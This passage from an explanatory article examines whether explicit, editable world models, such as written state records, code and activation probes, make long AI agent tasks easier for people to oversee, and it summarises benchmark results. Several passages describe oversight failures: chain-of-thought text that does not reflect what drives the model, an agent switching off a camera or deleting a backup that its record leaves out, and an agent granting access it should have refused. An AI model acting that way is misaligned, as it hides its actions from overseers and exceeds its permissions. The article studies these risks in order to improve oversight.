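# Training AI models to reason through explicit world models that people can inspect and edit

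## What an explicit world model is and why it might make long tasks easier to oversee

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result. Most agents today run on a large language model, and their actions are things like opening a web page, editing a file or calling another program. To choose well over many steps, an agent needs to keep track of the current situation and predict what its next action will change. The world model is the part that makes this prediction. In many agents it exists, if at all, only as a pattern in the network's weights, where nobody can read it. An explicit world model takes the form of text, program code or a part of the network that researchers have learned to read, so a person can check and correct it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models in text, describes many current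 agents as going straight from observation to action without one. For example, a coding agent may patch a file without working out what the change will do to the running program.

The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism could carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* follows the idea from there into AI. Around 1970 Terry Winograd built SHRDLU at MIT, a program that took typed English commands and moved a simulated arm over a table of coloured blocks. Winograd wrote the block world by hand, so the program could answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block, but hand-built models did not scale to messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world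 is its own best model". (The historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later protest that this ruled out traditional representation schemes and explicit goals but still allowed partial models of the world.) World models returned with machine learning, when neural networks began to build up approximations of their training environments by trial and error. The learned models could drive a virtual race car, but nobody could read them the way Winograd could read SHRDLU's, and it was sometimes doubtful that a network had learned one at all. One language model gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

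### A corridor with a locked door

In a simple example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3, the key is in cell 1, a locked door is in cell 4, and the goal is cell 5. Each move takes the agent one cell left or right. The agent picks up the key when it enters cell 1. The door opens if the agent has the key. Otherwise, a move into cell 4 fails and the agent stays where it is. The shortest plan takes six moves and starts with two moves away from the goal to get the key.

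| Move | Agent | Key | Door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | cell 3 | in cell 1 | locked |
| 1, left | cell 2 | in cell 1 | locked |
| 2, left | cell 1 | carried | locked |
| 3, right | cell 2 | carried | locked |
| 4, right | cell 3 | carried | locked |
| 5, right | cell 4 | carried | open |
| 6, right | cell 5 | carried | open |

Each row is a state: a description of how things stand at one moment, sufficient for predicting what follows. The word "sufficient" does most of the work. At the start and after move 4 the agent is in the same cell, yet a move to the right fails in one case and opens the door in the other. Position alone is therefore not a state, and the whereabouts of the key have to go in. The colour of the walls can stay out. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, give the condition as an equation, which in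 simplified form is

p(future observations | history, actions) = p(future observations | state, actions)

In words: once you have the state, knowing how the agent got there improves no prediction.

A transition is the step from one row to the next under an action, and a world model is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The field also uses the term more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that produce predictions and actions together. The narrower sense, which Li and colleagues also adopt, suits oversight better because a predicted transition is a definite statement that people can compare with what happened.

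A planner is a procedure that chooses actions by trying them out in a world model, and its horizon is how many steps ahead it looks. The corridor allows 64 sequences of six moves, exactly one of which ends at the goal, and a planner with a horizon of five finds no route to the goal.

Now change a single entry in the starting state, from "door locked" to "door open", and leave everything else alone. The best plan becomes two moves to the right. A change of this sort is an intervention: somebody deliberately alters one part of a system and holds the rest fixed, to see what depends on it. An agent that chooses its moves by consulting the state should now set off in the opposite direction. If it still walks left, it is choosing on some other basis, however accurate its written state may have looked. (The real door is still locked, so the edit is a test of the agent and would make a poor correction.)

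Often the agent cannot see everything it needs. Suppose that from cell 3 it cannot tell whether the door is locked. The best it can hold is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states. If the door is open with probability p, trying it first takes 2p + 7(1 − p) moves on average, since a failed attempt adds one move to the six-move plan of fetching the key. Fetching the key first always takes six moves, so trying the door is better on average when p is above 0.2. At p = 0.3, the door is probably locked, but the agent should still try it first. A reviewer who saw only the more likely state, "door locked", would mark that decision as a mistake.

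### Text, program or activations

A world model can be explicit in three places, and they differ in what a person gets to look at.

The language model may write the state down in words. For the corridor, the state could be as short as "Agent: cell 3. Key: cell 1. Door: locked. Goal: cell 5", and the model would write a new version after each move. Li and colleagues place such texts on a scale from free prose to records with fixed fields. Prose is easy for a language model to produce but does little to keep the description complete or consistent. Fixed fields make entities, preconditions and effects easier to track. In either form the language model still computes the transition itself, so a reader sees the result of each step but not the rule behind it.

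A code world model also lets people read the rule itself. A language model usually writes the program, which then computes the next state. *Memento 3* (2026) describes the practical benefit as turning transitions into functions that a planner can run and test directly. If the corridor program lacks the check for the key, a person can find the gap by reading a dozen lines, or by running a move to the right from cell 3 with no key and seeing the agent pass through a locked door. Code can be as wrong about the world as prose can, but its errors are the same each time, which makes them easier to find.

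The last place to look is inside the network. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, and the condition of the door may be recoverable from them even when the model never mentions a door. Researchers check this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the activations. They record activations over many runs, label each recording "locked" or "open", train the classifier on some of the runs and test it on the others. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers alter the activations until the probe's output is "open" and check whether the agent's first move changes. There is some theoretical reason to expect a capable agent to contain a world model. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must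 have learned one if it can achieve sufficiently varied multi-step goals.

### Why a chain of thought is not yet a world model

Many language models already write at length before they act. This free-form reasoning text, called the chain of thought, sometimes contains an explicit world model, but nothing requires it to. In the corridor, the model might write, "The door looks locked, so I should get the key first." That is sensible, but it leaves out where the agent, the key and the goal are. Three moves later the model may be writing about something else, and a reader who wants to know whether the agent has the key must piece the answer together from scattered remarks. Because the text has no fixed format, no simple program can compare it with the corridor entry by entry. There is also no single place to make a correction, since changing "locked" to "open" in the first sentence doesn't change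 the later sentences that assume the door is locked.

A deeper difficulty is that a model's written reasoning may serve to carry its computation forward rather than to explain it to a reader. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe solving a problem at a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word, so you would write whatever helps you continue after the next reset. Much of your calculation would leave no trace, and your abbreviations might mean something only to you, so an onlooker could find the board easy to read and still misunderstand it. A language model is in a similar position because the text so far is all that carries over from one computation to the next.

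Levy and colleagues sharpen this point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A procedure that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on its way to 42 needs those numbers, but a reader cannot tell from them how it computed each one. A second procedure could add ten to everything it writes and subtract ten from everything it reads. It would work just as well, but anyone who read its notes literally would get every number wrong. These are thought experiments and do not show that real models encode their text this way. But the paper also cites experiments in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers or disregarded details they had just written. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

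The whiteboard argument also applies to written states. Even a neat record with a field for the door is a string of tokens, which the network may interpret in its own way or ignore. Fixed fields and an update after every move deal with the gaps, the stale entries and the lack of anything to check against, but they do not make the agent's decisions depend on the record.

### What people hope to gain on long tasks

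The evaluation organisation METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its main measure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls a time horizon. This is a measure of task difficulty, not of how far ahead a planner looks, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models on newer and harder tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, which ordinary work seldom has. Even allowing for that, 27 hours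 is more than three working days for a person, and anyone checking whether the agent did the job properly has a great deal to read.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) mentions a benchmark whose runs can involve more than 150 calls to outside tools and 200,000 tokens of text, about as much as a long novel. An agent can make a mistake early in such a run whose effects show only near the end. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) lists typical mistakes, such as pursuing a search candidate after the evidence has contradicted it, or building on code that the agent never verified. If the agent kept a record with the line "parser: tests not yet run", a reviewer could catch the second mistake at step 40 by reading that line, and could correct the record before the agent based the next hundred steps on it.

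*World Models* (2026), another survey, expresses this hope with some confidence, saying that predictions in natural language allow "straightforward inspection" and make it easier for people to step in with corrections. The hope combines three claims that can fail independently, so each needs its own evidence.

One is that people can read the representation, which depends on its size and on who is reading. Anyone can follow the four entries in the corridor example, but the state of a large software project could run to thousands. Text that is clear to a domain expert may also be unclear to a generalist, or to a weaker AI model assigned to check it.

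Errors in an explicit world model can also be located. Suppose the agent walks into the locked door. A camera may have misread the door, the record may be out of date, the transition rule may omit the key, or the planner may have a bug, and all of these look the same from outside. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) divides the life of a world model into six stages, from incoming data to later updates, and errors can enter at each. Intermediate states help locate them. If a world model fails to record the key at move 2, it will wrongly predict a blocked door at move 5, and only a row-by-row comparison traces the fault to move 2. Wang and colleagues use this in training by scoring every state along a predicted trajectory, not just the last. An automatic procedure makes the corrections, so their results are evidence about whether errors can be found, but much weaker evidence about whether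 a person would find them.

The remaining claim is that editing the representation changes the agent's behavior in the way the edit implies. Upreti and colleagues include a similar idea in their definition, under which a record belongs to the agent's world model when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. They also point out that an agent with an adequate memory store can still fail to reconcile new information with what is stored there.

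Either of these properties can occur without the other. Researchers might find a pattern of activations that reliably turns the agent around in the corridor without being able to say what the pattern stands for. Or a written state might be clear, complete and correct while the agent bases its decisions on something else. The second case is more troubling for oversight, because a reviewer could approve a record that the agent is not acting on.

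*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious use of explicit world models. It combines a world model with a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification. The proof holds relative to the world model, so errors in the model matter even more here. If the model wrongly shows the corridor door as open, the verifier can correctly prove that two moves to the right reach the goal in the model, while the actual agent is stuck in cell 3 in front of a locked door.

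## Choosing what a written world state contains

In the corridor, the four facts to write down are fairly obvious, but on a real task somebody has to decide which facts the agent records, in what form, and how much it rewrites after each action. These choices affect both how well the agent performs and which errors a reviewer can catch, and the best format for one may be poor for the other.

### The corridor in five formats

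Take the moment after move 4, when the agent is back in cell 3 with the key.

| Format | What the agent has written | Easy to check | Easy to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | Started in cell 3. Left to 2. Left to 1, picked up key. Right to 2. Right to 3. | Each step, against the log of actions | The current situation, which the reader must work out |
| Prose summary | I have the key and am heading back to the door. | Whether the plan makes sense | The agent's exact position |
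| Fixed fields | Agent: 3. Key: carried. Door: locked. Goal: 5. | Every entry, even by a simple program | Anything that has no field |
| Map | . . A D G | That the door stands between agent and goal | The key, which is no longer in any cell |
| Changes only | 1: agent to 2. 2: agent to 1, key carried. 3: agent to 2. 4: agent to 3. | Which move altered which entry | Every later state, if one change is missing |

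A history leaves nothing out, but it grows with every action, and few reviewers will replay a run of several hundred steps. A summary stays short because it includes only what the model guesses will matter later.

Rewriting the whole state and recording only the changes lead to different errors. A model that rewrites everything can corrupt any entry at any step, even the position of the goal, which never moves. If the model writes only the changes, a program can copy the rest forward, but a single omission, such as the key at move 2, carries into every later state. Li and colleagues recommend whole states for compact settings such as text games, and changes for web pages, where a click may alter only a few elements of a page that is thousands of tokens long. They also cite a warning that prose descriptions of changes lose accuracy fastest as the horizon grows. Wang and colleagues, however,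 measured gains from recording changes in a fixed format.

### What is true, or what helps to predict

None of these formats determines which facts belong in the state. There are two standards for deciding, and they can give different answers about facts that matter to an overseer.

A belief state, p(state | history), gives the probability of each possible state of the world given the history so far. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that an exact belief state would suffice for both prediction and control, and treats an agent's memory as an approximation to one. Text can also only approximate a belief state, because n yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ possible states, and an exact belief about 100 facts takes about 10³⁰ probabilities.

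A predictive state keeps only what affects future observations. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman and Sutton (2001) proposed describing a situation entirely by predictions of what the agent would observe if it took various actions. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) calls these hypothetical trials "tests". After move 4 in the corridor, the state might contain "one move right leads to cell 4" and "two moves right lead to cell 5". Both are false at the start. This format is attractive because a person can check each entry by trying it. Wang and colleagues set the same kind of condition for a state, so two histories may share a state if they lead to the same future observations.

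Suppose the corridor has a security camera that the agent can switch off, and that nothing the agent will ever observe depends on the camera. Predictions of the agent's observations are then identical at every horizon whether or not it switched the camera off. If it did, the belief state includes "camera: off", which follows from the agent's own action, but the predictive state is complete without this entry. A human overseer would probably want to know about the camera before anything else in the record. The same problem arises when a coding agent deletes a backup it will never need to read.

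Training can push a model to leave out facts that don't help prediction. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a state and then predict the next observation from that state alone. The predictor never sees the history, so it cannot recover what the state omits. Part of the reward was the share of facts in the state whose removal made the prediction worse, so including a fact that didn't help prediction would lower that share. In TextWorld, a family of text adventure games, adding this reward raised compression from 46 to 58 words of history per word of state without making predictions nine steps ahead worse. But the researchers judged states against the facts needed to produce the next observation, so their scores could not show whether a state had lost anything else a person might care about.

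A belief state isn't automatically safer, since it covers only the variables its designer chose to include and will omit the camera if the designer forgot it. A more dependable approach is to list the facts an overseer needs and require the state to predict them. A similar requirement has worked for rewards. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that when a state predicts observations but only approximates rewards, the best policy under it can differ from the truly best one. Requiring the state to predict rewards exactly too removes the mismatch. Designers could likewise require the state to predict whether the camera is on, provided that somebody thinks of the question beforehand and can supply the true answer during training.

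### How the format changes performance

Neither standard specifies whether to use prose, fields or a map. *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, April 2026) compared such choices without training the models, varying only how the prompt described the situation. The prompt gave either the full history or a running summary of at most 25 tokens, and it used either prose or more structured formats. It also came as text alone, with an image, or with a text map that the model drew for itself.

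The tasks came in three sets. In Tower of Hanoi, the agent moves three disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, the agent crosses a grid to collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. The game's text uses varying synonyms for its characters. BabyAI has five grid-world tasks, ranging from walking to an object to placing one object next to another. The eight open models had between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent completed the task. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the score with the full history.

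| Model | Hanoi, history | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, history | Messenger, summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.14* |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.08 | 0.39* | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25* | 0.20 | 0.35* |
| Phi4-14B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 | 0.70* | 0.53 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.98* | 0.09 | 0.00 |
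| Llama3.3-70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Summaries helped seven of the eight models in Hanoi, where only the current arrangement of the disks matters. In Messenger, four models improved and four got worse. Llama3.1-8B, for instance, wrote that there were "entities nearby" but left out how far away they were. In BabyAI, which only the four image-capable models attempted, no difference was significant. Some of their summaries incorrectly stated that the agent had picked up an object, and the agent then stopped early. The absolute scores call for caution because Qwen3-VL-32B, playing Hanoi from a text summary, scores 0.98 here and 0.65 in the map experiment, apparently under the same conditions.

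Wong and colleagues also gave three models the correct Hanoi state from the simulator, to separate how well they write a summary from how well they use one. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the correct state. Llama3.1-8B followed the same pattern at lower scores, reaching 0.27 with the correct state, while LLaVA-Phi3 fell to zero. Errors in the summary therefore lowered the scores of two models, but a model with a perfect description of the three pegs could still fail to solve the puzzle. Likewise, an agent may still fail after a reviewer corrects its state.

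Alternatives to plain prose rarely improved performance significantly. Seven models tried three alternatives in both Hanoi and Messenger, and ten of the 42 comparisons with plain prose showed significant differences, nine of them declines. The one significant improvement was in Messenger, where DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.58 to 0.75 when the prose also stated the agent's position. A dictionary with a named list of disks for each peg seemed to help the same model in Hanoi (0.33 to 0.45, not significant), and successful agents used the empty lists to rule out illegal moves. But with the dictionary, Llama3.3-70B fell from 0.67 to 0.27. Wong and colleagues suggest that dictionaries suit models with more training on code and structured output. A matrix was the least reliable format in Hanoi, partly because models read the −1 that marks an empty place as a disk. In Messenger, purely symbolic states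 removed the names that models needed to tell the enemy from the goal.

A program generated these prompts, so the results measure how well models read a format and give little evidence of how well they would maintain a record in it. The results also suggest a compromise in which software could keep the record in fields, where a reviewer can check it, and turn it into sentences for the model.

Maps helped most when a capable model drew its own. In the study, self-drawn maps improved scores in 15 of 24 comparisons and lowered them in 5, while images improved scores in 10 and lowered them in 6. Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.10 to 1.00 on picking up a named object and from 0.40 to 1.00 on opening doors. Smaller models often drew nonsensical maps, and LLaVA-Phi3 fell from 0.52 to 0.12 on simple navigation. Qwen2.5VL-7B also fell on that task, from 0.96 to 0.60, although it gained on others.

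When Wong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5VL-7B a correct map for the pick-up task, it surprisingly scored only 0.16, compared with 0.24 with text alone and 0.68 with a map it drew itself. Their main explanation is that drawing the map makes the model work through the positions step by step, though they also allow that the supplied layout may have been unfamiliar. They tested only three small models on a single task, but the result is a concern for anyone who plans to correct an agent by giving it a better map.

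All eight models are far weaker than the systems that now run long tasks. There is also evidence against summaries. *ABBEL* (2025) found that models generally did worse when they saw only their own written beliefs than when they saw the full history. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that saw both also generally did better than those that saw only the beliefs, which suggests that the beliefs had left out something useful.

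### Recording certainty and sources

Suppose a reviewer learns that the corridor's door was open all along. Changing "locked" to "open" repairs one entry, but the camera that misread the door may have supplied others, and the agent may have drawn conclusions from the error. A fuller record would help with both:

- Door: locked. Certainty: probable. Source: camera, at the start.
- Plan: fetch the key. Rests on: door locked.

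A reviewer can use the certainty label to decide which entries to check first, the source to find other entries from the same camera, and the last field to see what to reconsider once the door entry changes. Researchers have tested each of these additions, mostly in separate systems.

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose state is a list of short claims, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". One model updates the list, and another chooses actions from the goal, the list and the latest observation. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the agent completed 79% of tasks across three kinds of text game. It completed 65% when the only labels were "confirmed" and "unknown", and 45% when a plain summary replaced the list. The model that wrote the summaries was kept fixed while the rest of the agent trained, so it is fairer to compare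 the 45% with the 57% the agent reached when the model that wrote the labelled claims was also kept fixed.

The labels themselves were not very accurate. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), where lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, but answering 50% every time would score 0.25. This may be partly because they counted "unknown" as a probability of zero. Separate labels also lose connections between facts. For example, "Key in cell 1: possible" and "key in cell 2: possible" do not record that finding the key in one cell rules out the other. The claims are also listed without sources.

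In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) tested a store that links each value to the observation behind it and to the value it replaced. If a client's budget goes from $30,000 to $50,000 and the client later retracts the increase, the store can go back to $30,000. In 140 such trials, it restored the old value every time the mistaken update had taken effect, while a version that deleted replaced values never did. Keeping all the raw text worked nearly as well, with 98% accuracy when the retraction came immediately and 92% when it came after 32 unrelated events. The structured store had a clearer advantage when reports conflicted. It kept both reports until new evidence arrived and then answered correctly 98% of the time, compared with 57% for raw text. On ordinary chat histories, however, its small language model missed updates that people mentioned in passing, and it gave outdated answers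 to a third of the questions about changed facts.

A written world state should trace its conclusions, as well as its facts, to what supports them. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions drawn from them. When they corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in place, accuracy on later questions was 0.907. Removing the conclusion raised it to 0.996. They then had a language model note which stored items supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, its notes covered only about half of the true dependencies but led to at least 95% of the conclusions that needed repair. Random notes with the same number of links led to about two thirds. Incomplete notes can be enough because many dependencies do not affect the result. For example, if an agent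 concludes that it can pass a door because it has the key, the conclusion holds whether the door is locked or open. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), recording what each stored verdict rests on was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls. This result holds only to the extent that the agent actually records its reasons.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) labels every derived item with both a source and a confidence, but an agent may not give the two labels equal weight. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a memory system that rewrote a casual, hedged remark as a flat statement that a user was an administrator, after which the agent granted access it should have refused. The agent responded to how confident the entry sounded, regardless of its source. A source field can therefore help a reviewer trace an error without changing what the agent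 does.

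## Training a model to write and update a world state

Prompting a model to use one of these formats does not make it good at keeping the record. Training can help, but there is no set of correct states to train on. Logs of past runs contain each action and the observation that followed, but rarely a written state for each moment, and two careful people would write different ones. Researchers therefore judge a state by the predictions made from it. Wang and colleagues took this approach in a system published in October 2026. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to write a state and predict how it changes over up to 20 actions.

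### Prediction in three stages

The same network performs three stages, each with a different prompt. Encoding turns the history so far into a written state. The transition predicts how a list of planned actions will change that state. Decoding turns the resulting state into the text the agent would observe. In the corridor, encoding might produce "agent: cell 3, key: carried, door: locked". For a move to the right, the transition would change this to "agent: cell 4, key: carried, door: open", and decoding would produce something like "The door opens and you step into the doorway."

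Only the encoding stage receives the history, the same restriction that Gao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wang's, had used in June 2026. Without it, the model could write "banana" as its state every time and still predict perfectly, so good predictions would be no evidence of a good state. With it, the later stages need different states for histories with different futures, because otherwise at least one prediction will be wrong. Real models never predict perfectly, so the team also proved a version with a margin of error:

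I(next observation; history | state, action) ≤ ε

The left side is the information about the next observation that is in the history but missing from the state. On the right, ε is the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones, measured as a KL divergence. If the model's prediction errors are small, its state can have lost only a little of the information about the next observation.

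Gao and colleagues trained models with and without the restriction on TextWorld and compared the models' states with the facts needed to produce the next observation. They scored the states using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and unnecessary facts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the restriction made little difference one step ahead (0.305 against 0.290), but nine steps ahead it roughly doubled the score, from 0.106 to 0.210.

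### Three ways to look several steps ahead

The transition is where Wang and colleagues departed from earlier work. They compared three versions of it.

The recursive version predicts one step at a time and feeds each predicted state back in, so a horizon of ten takes ten calls to the model. This exposes every intermediate state, but a mistake in one state carries into the next. If the model fails to record the key at move 2 in the corridor, the final state will have the agent stuck in cell 3 instead of at the goal.

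The direct version takes the starting state and all six actions and writes only the final state. Because it writes no intermediate states, it can't carry a mistake from one to the next, but a reviewer also has none to inspect if the final state is wrong.

In the third version, which they call structured reasoning, the model also receives everything at once, but it writes a list of edits with one entry per action:

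| Move | Edit |
| --- | --- |
| 1, left | agent: cell 2 |
| 2, left | agent: cell 1; key: carried |
| 3, right | agent: cell 2 |
| 4, right | agent: cell 3 |
| 5, right | agent: cell 4; door: open |
| 6, right | agent: cell 5 |

A short conventional program applies the edits in order and produces the state after each move. These intermediate states are for scoring and inspection, and the model never receives them as input.

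If the model leaves the key out of edit 2, the entry for the key will still be wrong from then on. But when the model writes edit 5, its input includes the starting state and all six actions, so it can work out that the agent passed through cell 1 and can open the door. The final position may then be right. The protection is only partial, because the input also includes the model's own earlier edits, and a wrong edit may mislead it.

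In most environments, an edit lists new values for the entries that changed. In text adventures, where entries can contain other entries, each edit contains explicit "set" and "remove" instructions. The model names the entries itself, and they can include things it has inferred, such as a trend in a company's sales. *CASSANDRA* (2026), a system that models changes in program code, also has its functions return changes rather than whole states, citing earlier evidence that language models predict changes more reliably.

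### Learning without reference states

Training starts with examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which writes several complete attempts at each training problem. Each attempt contains a state, a list of edits and a final prediction. Wang and colleagues keep an attempt if its final prediction is close enough to what happened and all its parts have the right format. They delete GPT-5.2's free-form reasoning and train the small model to reproduce the rest. They check only the final prediction for accuracy, so an attempt with a wrong intermediate state can end up in the training data.

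The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model samples several states for each history, several lists of edits for each state, and several final predictions for each list. Gao and colleagues sample four at each step, so one history gives 64 predictions. Each prediction receives a reward, and each state or list of edits receives the average reward of the predictions that followed from it. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares alternatives sampled from the same point. If one of four states led to better predictions than the other three, the model becomes more likely to write states like it. This method works even though the states and edits are made of discrete words, which the usual gradient calculations cannot pass through. Gao and colleagues report that it takes 90 GPU-hours per thousand training steps, compared with about 5 for ordinary supervised training of a model that predicts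 straight from the history.

Wang and colleagues compute the reward as

reward = format × (α₁ · final accuracy + α₂ · predictive gain + α₃ · intermediate accuracy)

where the α's are fixed weights. Format is 1 for well-formed output and 0 otherwise, so malformed output earns nothing. Final accuracy compares the predicted observation with the one in the log. For intermediate accuracy, the program replays the edits up to each step, and the reward includes the average accuracy of the observations predicted from those states. A trajectory that goes wrong at move 2 and comes right by luck at move 6 thus earns less than one that was right throughout.

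Predictive gain is the least familiar term:

predictive gain = max(0, accuracy from the state − accuracy from the raw history) / τ

Here the model also makes a prediction directly from the full history, without writing a state, and τ is a scaling constant. Suppose that prediction has an accuracy of 0.80. The gain is then 0.10/τ for a state that leads to an accuracy of 0.90, 0.05/τ for one that leads to 0.85, and zero rather than negative for one that leads to 0.70. A state can lead to a more accurate prediction than the full history, even though it cannot contain more information about the future, because it can put that information in a more usable form. For example, it can record that the agent has the key instead of leaving that fact in an event forty lines back.

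The team computed the raw-history accuracies once and used them as fixed baselines during reinforcement learning. In effect, accuracy above these baselines counts for more than accuracy below them. As the model improves for any reason, it will exceed the baselines more often, so a positive gain does not prove that writing the state caused the improvement.

### Accuracy at short and long horizons

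Wang and colleagues tested the system in three simulated environments. ScienceWorld has 30 kinds of school-science task, such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. Jericho is a collection of old text adventures, and they used seven of them, including *Zork I*. In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a company and sets its price, capacity and two kinds of spending each week. The company histories are long, with a median of about 14,500 tokens.

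Later moments may be harder to predict in themselves, so the researchers kept the target fixed when comparing horizons. To predict week 30 one step ahead, the model gets the history up to week 29 and one action, while at a horizon of ten it gets the history up to week 20 and ten actions. The ScienceWorld scores below are F1 over the facts in the predicted observation. The CEO-Bench scores are 100 minus the average percentage error in cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues, with each error capped at 100%.

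| Method | ScienceWorld, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 week | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From history, recursive | 94.45 | 84.70 | 73.66 | 92.48 | 84.34 | 70.28 |
| From history, direct | 97.00 | 91.19 | 79.62 | 89.04 | 82.72 | 74.81 |
| From state, recursive | 93.32 | 88.56 | 85.42 | 92.24 | 82.81 | 72.22 |
| From state, direct | 91.45 | 88.19 | 87.79 | 92.25 | 83.28 | 78.50 |
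| From state, edits (full system) | 96.36 | 92.53 | 89.38 | 93.76 | 88.07 | 81.73 |

At ten steps, the full system leads clearly in both environments. It also scores higher than its teacher, GPT-5.2, which reached 68.21 on ScienceWorld and 69.46 on CEO-Bench at that horizon with the best of three prompts. On ScienceWorld, however, predicting directly from the history is slightly better at one step, and its lead grows at three steps, where it scores 95.78 and the full system scores 93.01.

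The short-horizon losses are much larger in Jericho. One step ahead, the full system scores 25.5 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the true text, while the recursive method that reads the raw history scores 38.0. The system's average error in predicting the game's score is 1.28 points, about six times that method's 0.22. By 20 steps the order has reversed, with an error of 2.20 for the system and 3.07 for direct prediction from history. The system probably does worse at short horizons because a written state loses exact wording and numbers from recent history, which matter most for predicting the next observation. In one example the model described the correct room but gave the score as 15 when it was 10. An overseer checking the agent's next action would be working at these short horizons.

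The comparison also favours the full system in one respect. Both history-based methods had only supervised training, whereas the full system also had reinforcement learning on the accuracy measures that appear in the results. The stages of training on CEO-Bench show how much this contributed:

| Training | 1 week | 10 weeks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning without teacher examples | 91.96 | 28.98 | 61.12 |
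| Teacher examples only | 92.59 | 75.21 | 83.49 |
| Then reinforcement learning on final accuracy | 92.82 | 76.76 | 84.86 |
| With predictive gain added | 93.01 | 80.98 | 86.58 |
| With intermediate accuracy added | 93.76 | 81.73 | 87.35 |

With teacher examples alone, the system averages 83.49, which is 1.64 points above direct prediction from history. The final system leads direct prediction by 5.50 points, so most of the lead came from reinforcement learning. On ScienceWorld, the system had almost no lead before that stage (89.08 against 88.94). The edits also contribute. With the same training, up to and including predictive gain, the direct version averaged 83.53 and the edit version averaged 86.58. The last step in the table, from 86.58 to 87.35, is small, and Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these averages.

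The most striking result is the drop to 61.12 without teacher examples. One week ahead, the model trained this way is nearly as good as the others, but at ten weeks it scores 28.98, well below the 59.20 achieved by repeating the last known figures. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to early attempts that mostly produce malformed or uninformative states, which give reinforcement learning little to build on. The teacher may mainly need to demonstrate the format. The model that writes the labelled claims in Singh and colleagues' text-game agent, described above, also began with teacher examples. More than 96% of its output had the right format from the first step of reinforcement learning, but the correctness of its claims started near the bottom of the scale and rose during training.

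A smaller experiment compared ways of writing out the intermediate reasoning on 500 ScienceWorld examples. Qwen3-4B scored 0.556 when it wrote edits to the state, 0.499 when it rewrote the whole state after every action, and 0.465 when it reasoned in free-form text. GPT-5.2 scored 0.625, 0.597 and 0.606 respectively. Edits scored highest for both models, but their lead over free-form reasoning was 0.091 for Qwen3-4B and only 0.019 for GPT-5.2, the stronger model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the smaller lead is a reason not to assume that much more capable models would gain as much from edits.

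### Different actions and a planted falsehood

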